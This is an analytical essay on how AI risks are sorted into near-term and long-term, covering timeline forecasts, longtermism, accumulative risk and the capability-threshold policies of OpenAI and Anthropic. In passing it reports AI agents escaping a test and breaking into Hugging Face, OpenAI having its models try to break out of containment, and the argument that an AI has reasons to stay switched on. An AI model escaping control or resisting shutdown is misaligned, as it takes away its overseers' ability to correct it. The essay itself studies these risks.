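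This leaves out harms that fall short of catastrophe. A developer whose agents break into another company could face lawsuits and investigations. The risks that people call long-term can therefore be expensive for a company well before any catastrophe.

Concern about the distant future doesn't always go with leniency towards companies. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory tests that would apply to his own company, although a large developer can afford such tests more easily than a small rival. Eiras and colleagues thought catastrophic AI might never arrive, yet they wanted to protect developers from liability for most misuse by others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that companies' public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. This weakens the claim that companies use talk of extinction to hide those harms, but a company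 may still say little about harms that don't hurt its brand.

### Evaluating a risk and the politics of risk

A warning can be both self-serving and true, so we can't infer how likely a catastrophe is from a company's motives. Sætra and Danaher therefore separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. To evaluate a risk, we ask how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much people could do about it. The politics of risk includes who gains when people discuss a danger, and what we concede by treating dangers as separate items that experts can measure objectively.

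They recommend evaluating risks with the ordinary methods of corporate risk management. They plot likelihood against impact in a matrix, and tentatively give runaway AI a low likelihood and a very high impact. Bias gets an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. They compare this to a chemical company that might spill something next week and might also have a business model with no future, where competent executives would work on both problems.

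This answers the objection about speculation fairly well. A matrix can include extinction without giving it the same standing as discrimination, and officials might reasonably acknowledge the risk but tolerate it for now. The matrix can also deal with the misleading label, as long as those who fill it in count all the years of damage from bias under impact.

The claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms involves both evaluation and politics. If attention is scarce, critics can argue that the risk of extinction gets more of it than its probability and severity justify, and their opponents can answer with evidence. Sætra and Danaher suggest that both camps might even support the same law if it covered both sets of risks. The two sides wouldn't have to agree on what matters most to do so.

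No matrix can settle the dispute over responsibility. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the 2023 statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference", and Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said that people who warn of extinction were "not natural allies". Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics who see the warnings this way would take part in agreeing on a matrix. These critics have some reason to refuse, because a company that helped choose which risks to include might leave out the water its data centres use or the pay of the people who label its data.

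Loi and colleagues say AlgorithmWatch is nevertheless developing tools to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, with a systematic way to compare risks, a frank account of the method's limits, and input from a diverse range of people. If the people affected by an AI system helped choose which risks to assess, the company that built it would have less power to leave out the risks from its own product.

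## Objections from researchers who study catastrophic risk

Many researchers who study catastrophic risk also dislike the time labels, but their reasons differ from AlgorithmWatch's. They think "long-term" makes a danger sound distant when it may be only years away, and encourages people to put off work that has to start early. The word also resembles "longtermism", so readers may assume that only people with unusual views about the far future need to worry.

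### Whether "long-term" means far away

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) proposed abandoning the near-term and long-term labels. He wrote that as late as 2021, most estimates of the time until AI could rival humanity for control were measured in decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which he considered the most respected analysis of the period, gave a median date of about 2050. By 2024, many estimates had fallen below ten years. He thought it was confusing to call an event "long-term" if many leading experts believed it might happen this decade.

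Neither of the main schemes defines long-term risks as distant. Amodei gave no years for his long-term category, and Eiras and colleagues tied theirs to a technical advance, so the long-term risks in either scheme could arise at any time. But few senators who hear "long-term risk" will expect something that could happen within their six-year term.

Häggström also noticed that estimates get shorter closer to San Francisco. People there may know more, since some see models before the public does. But they may also talk mostly to each other, and many own shares in companies that benefit from excitement about AI. One of his examples was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so a sceptic in 2024 could fairly have asked for better evidence.

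Even a correct forecast of when powerful AI will arrive doesn't give the date of a catastrophe. Häggström's outline of the case for existential risk has three claims, and only the second is about timing: it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control, people could do so fairly soon, and the machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless developers prevent it.

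Häggström bases the claim about goals on two ideas from Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The first is that a system can combine great intelligence with almost any ultimate goal, and the second is that almost any goal gives it reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. He admits that this is not strictly proven, so someone could expect superhuman AI in 2028 and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

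### Forecasts of different events

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. Both chose earlier dates partly because the task lengths METR measures were growing faster than they had assumed.

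In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple method based on "uplift", here the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, which gives this formula:

months until an automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's best guesses in the AI Futures Project post are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 for d. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or spring 2028.

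The estimated date depends heavily on how much AI helps engineers now, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo thought the true figure could be as low as about 1.04, which would push it back to spring 2030. The group was somewhat reassured that this method gave similar dates to two others, one based on task lengths and one on AI companies' revenue. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admitted they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

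The forecasts changed again after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings that AI's own contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. AI reaches this level at roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will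 arrive before 2028.

Cotra has moved even further from her old estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already met its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause.

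The new forecasts rely heavily on one study of one company, and METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were sceptical. They complained of a lack of rigour or suggested that heavy spending on computing power explained the gains. METR, however, had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

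KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A reader might otherwise suspect the company of exaggerating, because it was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

Other forecasters expect much slower change. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The forecasting website Metaculus also gives dates for two questions about general AI, each answered by about 1,800 to 1,900 people.

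| Source and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Unclear whether the forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
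| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |

These forecasts are of different events. A company might prefer AI to its human programmers years before AI could do the work of a good lawyer or accountant. Even the two Metaculus dates, both from the same month, are four years apart because the questions set different standards.

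The forecast also depends on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This figure is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other, but it is clearly wrong to report, without the condition, that these experts expect AGI in 2050.

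None of the dates is for a disaster, either. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until AI gains some ability from the times until it affects the physical world, people can no longer change the outcome, AI has visibly taken over, and everyone is dead. A forecast about programmers is little help in predicting the last of these without further assumptions.

But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and such AI seems at least as hard to build as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional. Some of the institute's experts may have shortened their forecasts since METR's study, and a deliberate slowdown could delay AI in the real world. Even so, the two groups probably disagree by a decade or more about when nearly the same kind of AI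 will arrive.

### When the work has to start

The case for early work doesn't depend on the short forecasts being right. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued from a survey that superintelligence was too far away to be a threat. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, an association of AI researchers sent 193 of its fellows one question on his behalf, asking when "we" would achieve an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

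In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that the survey hadn't asked about threats. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought that experts' dates tended to be too early, but both men took the danger seriously. When Bostrom surveyed highly cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

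In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a personal insult to Bostrom and said that they all agreed on the need for data. He didn't answer the point about climate change. His survey respondents were right that superintelligence wouldn't arrive in the first ten years, which ended in March 2026. But this would justify having waited to prepare only if enough time remains to do so.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. He still wanted to start work on safety early, because he thought it would take several decades of research and coordination, as he explained in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). For example, if the work takes 30 years and the harm comes in 2050, people should have started in 2020.

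Because the date of the harm is uncertain, planners also have to consider the early end of the range. Six of Etzioni's 80 respondents expected superintelligence between 2026 and 2041. If they were right, a 30-year programme would have had to begin by 2011 at the latest, five years before the survey. Six respondents out of 80 doesn't mean a 7.5% probability, but it gives planners little reason to relax.

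Muehlhauser gave no evidence for "several decades", and he accepted that the problem might be easier than it looked. He mentioned the damage that chemicals did to the ozone layer, which countries solved once they acted together. Early work also has to be useful. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about dates than about whether work on superhuman AI was important and tractable at that time. A researcher in 2014 couldn't know that the leading systems of 2026 would grow out of chatbots, so some of the technical work from those years may not apply to these systems.

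The forecasts of November 2026 make the same argument more urgent. If safety takes decades of work and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the work cannot be finished in time unless the AI is delayed. Lifland and colleagues draw this conclusion and want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

### People who are already alive

Longtermists treat shaping the far future as a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. Many AI safety researchers came from effective altruism, the movement that longtermism grew out of, and made this argument in public. Häggström also made it and still thinks it is valid, but he now prefers to point out that AI could kill all of us and our loved ones within years. He worries that talk of people thousands or millions of years from now makes the danger sound less urgent.

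The simpler argument for reducing catastrophic risk requires only the belief that it is bad for people to die. An airline passenger who wants the engines inspected is worried about the people on the plane, not about the descendants they might have. Similarly, a government doesn't need a theory about the distant future to justify spending money on preventing a pandemic.

The argument that catastrophic risk matters because it threatens people now alive depends on when the catastrophe would happen. A catastrophe in 2035 would affect most of today's population, and one in 2050 would affect today's ten-year-olds in their thirties. One in 2150 would affect almost nobody alive now, so worrying about it requires some concern for future people. All the dates in the table fall within the expected lifetime of a healthy teenager in a rich country. The argument is weaker if AGI takes more than a century,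 as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts think it might.

Longtermism can still affect how much someone would pay to prevent a particular disaster. Suppose that one disaster would kill 99% of humanity and another would kill everyone. If only people now alive count, the second is about 1% worse. A longtermist would think it far worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing. They might spend a great deal on a shelter that would save only the last 1%. But most precautions against AI, such as testing a model before release, would make both disasters less likely, so people can support them without agreeing about the far future.

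### The argument that change will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. They argue that powerful technologies spread slowly because people and organisations take time to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

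In September 2026, Narayanan made a related argument about AI research in response to Anthropic's chart of how far AI had automated the company's work. He argued that companies can automate tasks without speeding up progress, and can speed up progress without causing an intelligence explosion. He cited software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster, and where it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects companies to give AI every task they can specify clearly, but people would still do the vaguer work that connects those tasks, which would limit the pace of progress.

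METR's study, published two months later, is evidence against part of this, since AI did seem to speed up progress at Anthropic. But the finding concerned well-specified tasks, the kind Narayanan expects AI to take over. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

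Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI helps to improve itself but doubts that the process will run away. A runaway process would require each improvement to lead to at least as much further improvement, and Naam estimates that the effect would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He wrote this before METR's report, and he conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

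Slow adoption delays some harms much more than others. Mass unemployment can't happen until thousands of employers have bought AI systems and reorganised around them, but a loss of control could begin inside the company that built the system, before it has any customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. Narayanan himself thinks human control could break down if AI developed its own successors without people involved, and he considers such development a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power.

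He and Kapoor can also point out that earlier forecasts of rapid change have failed. *AI 2027* is a recent case that its authors have checked in detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 their group had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90%. In the scenario, China also merged its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. But in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

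Those estimates measure different things, so the scenario may have overestimated progress on some of them and underestimated it on others. Naam thinks it greatly overestimated progress on practical work. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. The record of failed predictions is therefore a good reason to distrust any exact date, but it is weak evidence that powerful AI is decades away.

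### A label or a range of probabilities

Häggström is right that people should stop using "long-term" on its own for these risks. But the forecasts don't justify moving them all to the near-term category, which would hide the disagreement just as much. Even specialists who answer the same survey can disagree widely. Slate Star Codex describes an older survey in which several experts were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others saw a chance of 20% or less by 2100. The blog presents this mainly as evidence that AI researchers are very unsure.

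Attaching a range of probabilities to the label is better than dropping it, because governments still need some idea of how long they have. The range should apply to a named event and include the forecaster's conditions. A combined range of "2027 to 2050" would be almost useless, since an official couldn't tell whether it referred to programmers' jobs or all office jobs.

Brendan Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder shows how a range can be more useful than a single date. His group's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If Halstead is right, automated coders will probably arrive before a regulator who needs until January 2030 to train inspectors is ready. But his forecast also includes a 20% chance, which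 a single date in 2028 would leave out, that they won't exist even by 2035. That is a reason not to build the whole agency around them.

The probability that superhuman AI arrives by a given date should be stated separately from the probability that it then causes harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by that date. The chance of such a catastrophe by 2032 is then 5%. Someone who accepts Häggström's argument about goals might raise the 10% a great deal, and someone who shares Narayanan's view might lower both numbers. Separate estimates would let them argue about the number they disagree on.

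Ranges go out of date too. Lifland said that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's study. A government can't rewrite its plans every time a forecast changes, so it should prefer plans that work across a wide range of arrival dates. Zvi, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, recommends preparing both for its arrival that year and for a longer wait. Printing the date of each forecast beside it would also help, because readers would know to ask what had changed since.

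## Other ways to sort the same risks

A range of dates is better than a bare label, but people who call a risk "near-term" or "long-term" often mean something besides its date. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the two labels mix together four things: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far into the future its effects reach (impacts), how well people understand the issue (certainty), and how large the harm could be (extremity).

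All four are matters of degree. A typical near-term issue involves existing systems and effects that people can already see, while a typical long-term issue involves much more advanced AI and a huge harm that nobody has observed. The labels work for these typical cases but not for a risk that is near-term in one respect and long-term in another.

### Four dimensions in place of a label

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish two meanings of "near-term" and "long-term", one about AI's capabilities and one about its impacts. They think researchers' choice of subject has more to do with how certain or extreme the risks are. Preventing the largest possible harms usually requires work on speculative questions, so researchers who insist on solid evidence have to leave some of those harms alone. They suspect that this tension contributes much to the divide between the near-term and long-term camps.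 Moral beliefs also matter, since a person who thinks society should help the worst off first may work on AI and social justice whatever they believe about superintelligence.

To show what the labels obscure, they plot capabilities from present to advanced, left to right, and impacts from immediate to lasting, bottom to top. They place the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, in the bottom left corner, with present systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, is near the top and spans the full width because it covers lasting effects of both present and advanced systems. They think researchers have neglected the upper left, which covers the lasting effects of present or slightly better systems. Their examples include lasting inequality and products that need large amounts of data and change what people expect to keep private.

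They placed their own research in the upper left, mainly because they thought others had neglected it. This was an informed impression, since they didn't count papers.

The next table rates two risks on all four dimensions, using the evidence available in late 2026. The ratings are judgements that some readers will dispute.

| Dimension | Loss of trust caused by fake media | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
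| Capabilities | Existing image, voice and text generators are enough | Existing models help with planning; guiding a novice all the way to a weapon may take better ones |
| Impacts | Start at once and may build up over decades | An attack could kill people within weeks and disrupt society for years |
| Certainty | High that fakes are common, low that they have reduced trust | High that AI helps novices on paper, low that it helps them in a laboratory |
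| Extremity | Moderate in most cases, but very large if people stop believing true warnings | Very high |

Amodei's "short-term" label for misinformation fits the capabilities row but not the impacts row. On biological misuse, he disagrees with Eiras and colleagues about capabilities and certainty, but both sides accept that an attack could be extremely severe.

Certainty has two entries in each column because each risk is a chain of events. Researchers can be sure that fakes exist without knowing whether people trust institutions less as a result. A single rating of "medium" would not show which step is uncertain.

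Certainty is also different from probability. Astronomers understand asteroid impacts well, and they know that a large one is very unlikely next year. The four dimensions therefore don't supply the probability a government needs to set priorities, or the time a remedy takes. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to help researchers explain their choices to each other, and their scheme is better suited to that than to setting a budget. They admit that nobody yet has the answers needed to place an issue on the plot, but they hope the arguments about placement will be productive.

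### When smaller harms add up

Rating risks one at a time can also miss how they combine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a sudden, large-scale event causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system takes over the world's resources, including people, to make as many paperclips as possible.

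The accumulative route involves many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. No single AI system has to be superintelligent. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, since one car's emissions hardly matter but the total can change the climate.

She illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has polluted public debate, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots follow, and people who no longer trust official information can't agree on how to respond. Governments struggle with crises at home, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

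The harms in the story spread because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another. The harms also reinforce themselves, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

A near-term harm that is fairly minor by itself may still contribute to an existential risk. Sætra and Danaher's matrix of likelihood and impact would not show this contribution, because it has separate ratings for bias and runaway AI. An official could rate every present harm correctly and still underestimate their combined danger.

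A simple formula, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows what the hypothesis depends on:

R(t) = R(0) − (d − r) × t

Here R is a society's resilience, measured as the largest shock from which it can recover, d is the resilience AI takes away each year, r is the resilience people restore each year, and t is the number of years. If resilience starts at 100, AI takes away 5 points a year, and people restore 3, resilience falls to 80 after ten years, and the society can no longer recover from a shock of 90. If people restore 5 points a year instead, resilience doesn't fall. Harms that make each other worse would increase d over time, so resilience would fall faster and faster.

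The evidence about d and r is limited and mixed. The effect of one persuasive conversation with an AI mostly faded within ten months, which suggests that some damage fades without intervention. Sexual deepfakes do longer-lasting harm to their victims, but researchers haven't shown that this harm makes a whole society less able to survive a crisis.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread everywhere, but it is poor evidence that the world couldn't recover, because global connections also helped distribute vaccines.

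The trigger in her story is also too large for her hypothesis. She argues that a fragile society could collapse after a "modest perturbation", but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. If a bank failure or a poor harvest had brought down the weakened world of 2040, the story would have illustrated the hypothesis better.

She acknowledges that evidence is missing. Researchers would need to model how the harms interact and check those models against historical data and controlled experiments. They would also need warning signs that a society is close to a critical threshold, and a way to estimate the probability of collapse. One practical test would be to compare similar regions after the same kind of shock, such as a flood, and see whether those with more AI-assisted fraud and job loss recover more slowly. Without tests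 like this, a believer could claim that any calm year hid gradual damage.

Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but there is little direct evidence for either. She also allows for a weaker version, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that humanity could survive. The weaker version needs less proof because the collapse doesn't have to be permanent, and it would still be a good reason to take the interactions seriously.

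She recommends combining two kinds of oversight, one for each route. For the decisive route, she proposes central control of advanced AI, similar to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she wants separate bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### How capability thresholds work

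Kasirzadeh's proposals are mostly for governments. AI companies have developed a narrower method based on tests rather than dates. The developer defines a dangerous level of ability in advance, tests its models for it, and adds stronger safeguards when a model reaches that level or when the developer can no longer rule it out. If AI progresses faster than expected, the safeguards should also come sooner, without anyone having to correct a forecast.

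Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI followed in December 2023. The 2025 version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, focuses on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

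*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the two levels that OpenAI sets in each area. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. The earlier safeguards make sense for a system that might break out of a test, because a check just before release would come too late.

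Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

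These pauses slowed OpenAI down, which makes them better evidence that the method works than any promise. But the threshold wasn't the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for urgency, Astra's possible abilities and the attack on Hugging Face. Astra had no part in that attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. A company can therefore be careful with its most capable model and still have a serious accident with another.

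OpenAI has since put more weight on what a model can reach, as well as what it can do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them, so the test of the safeguards gets harder as the models improve.

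### Anthropic's rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

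The new policy has four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that can automate research or greatly speed it up. At each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, for example, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. It includes security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model only in its recommendations for the industry.

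Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and couldn't show that the risk of catastrophe was under control. It would also delay to match its competitors if every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures. It must publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They came to see it more favourably because the old policy had an "escape clause" that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was moving ahead without similar ones, so the promise to pause was never unconditional. They would rather have a company admit this than leave in place a promise it won't honour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says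 the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Both points are reasonable. An employee who joined Anthropic because of the promise has a legitimate complaint even if the new policy is more honest. For everyone else, the main lesson is that a voluntary promise is weakest under heavy competition, which may be when people need it most. OpenAI has a similar exception. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise.

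### Who decides that a model has reached a threshold

Companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. The company must bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is highly capable and the public version of the risk report omits so much that readers can't assess it. Anthropic and its oversight bodies decide whether both conditions hold. Since April 2026, one of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has also been able to request a review.

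Williams and Freund describe the arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". For example, one goal on the roadmap was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic marked it complete in April 2026 because it had chosen two projects and started work on them. This fairly counts as launching them, but it doesn't mean that anyone's data or models were safer.

A company may also have an incentive not to find that a model has crossed a threshold, because the finding can trigger expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for the rewrite. Even an honest company can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating research, it said that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than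 we would like".

The thresholds also change. In February, the threshold for new weapons concerned models that could significantly help a team cause far more damage than Covid-19. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the damage need only be comparable to the pandemic's, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The lower level of damage makes the threshold easier to reach, while the specialist requirement probably makes it harder. An outsider who knew only that a model was "below the threshold" in both months couldn't tell whether the judgements meant the same thing.

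Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for research. It now covers AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, as well as a doubling in the speed of progress, which Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If AI training normally becomes 9 times as effective in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, it would have to become about 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether it has reached the threshold, so Cotra's opinion doesn't count.

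The obvious remedy would be outside inspectors with a legal right to see the evidence. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation. The companies' policies have already served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Harms without a threshold

Neither company sets a threshold for bias or job losses. Anthropic says its policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that its rules for users and its research on society address other concerns. This division is reasonable as long as nobody treats the thresholds as a complete list of AI's risks.

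Some harms would be hard to fit into the method. The number of suicidal people who confide in ChatGPT grows with its user base, and job losses depend on what thousands of employers decide, so neither harm begins at a particular test score.

OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track also exclude slow harms that people could still repair, because a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Kasirzadeh's accumulative route fits these rules badly, since each disruption is gradual and people can repair much of the damage until the final collapse.

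OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main safety policy in 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its terms of use and investigations of misuse. A year later, experiments found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters. OpenAI does cover harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, in a separate document about its legal obligations. Regulation seems to have widened the list of risks the company assesses, even though its main safety policy had narrowed.

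Capability thresholds can help a developer decide when to act, but someone still has to choose which risks get one, and the two companies also disagree about cyberattacks. OpenAI makes them one of its three main areas, while Anthropic's rewrite has no threshold for them and drops the earlier policy's references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may think such attacks are unlikely to be catastrophic, but the company gave no explanation.

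### Whether the middle period is common ground

Baum's medium-term hypothesis can mean either that presentists and futurists would both consider the period before human-level AI important, or that they should, given their values. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, he argued mainly for the second claim, but he accepted that the first matters more for ending the dispute.

Autonomous weapons show how the hypothesis could work. Presentists worry that the weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, though medium-term AI might be able to. Futurists worry that the weapons could contribute to an arms race towards much more powerful AI. Both groups would therefore have reasons to study them, even if they never agreed about superintelligence.

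The hypothesis depends on continuity, which has held up well so far, at least for techniques. People who study either group's concerns often study the same models.

Research towards general AI also makes money now, because the leading companies sell the models they build along the way. This gives the two camps a shared subject, since the same company may make both a chatbot that gives bad advice to a teenager and agents that escape from a test. But Baum warned that such profits could make the research much harder to govern.

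The length of the middle period also matters. Baum expected that a very long one would probably include a stretch that interested neither side. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there is hardly any middle period left in which the two sides' interests could overlap.

It is much less clear whether the camps will cooperate. Inspectors with legal access to the companies could be useful to both, but an interest in the same subjects may not be enough for cooperation when critics such as Emily Bender distrust the other side's motives. Baum seems to have been right that both sides have reasons to care about the same things, but there is little evidence that they have worked together as a result.

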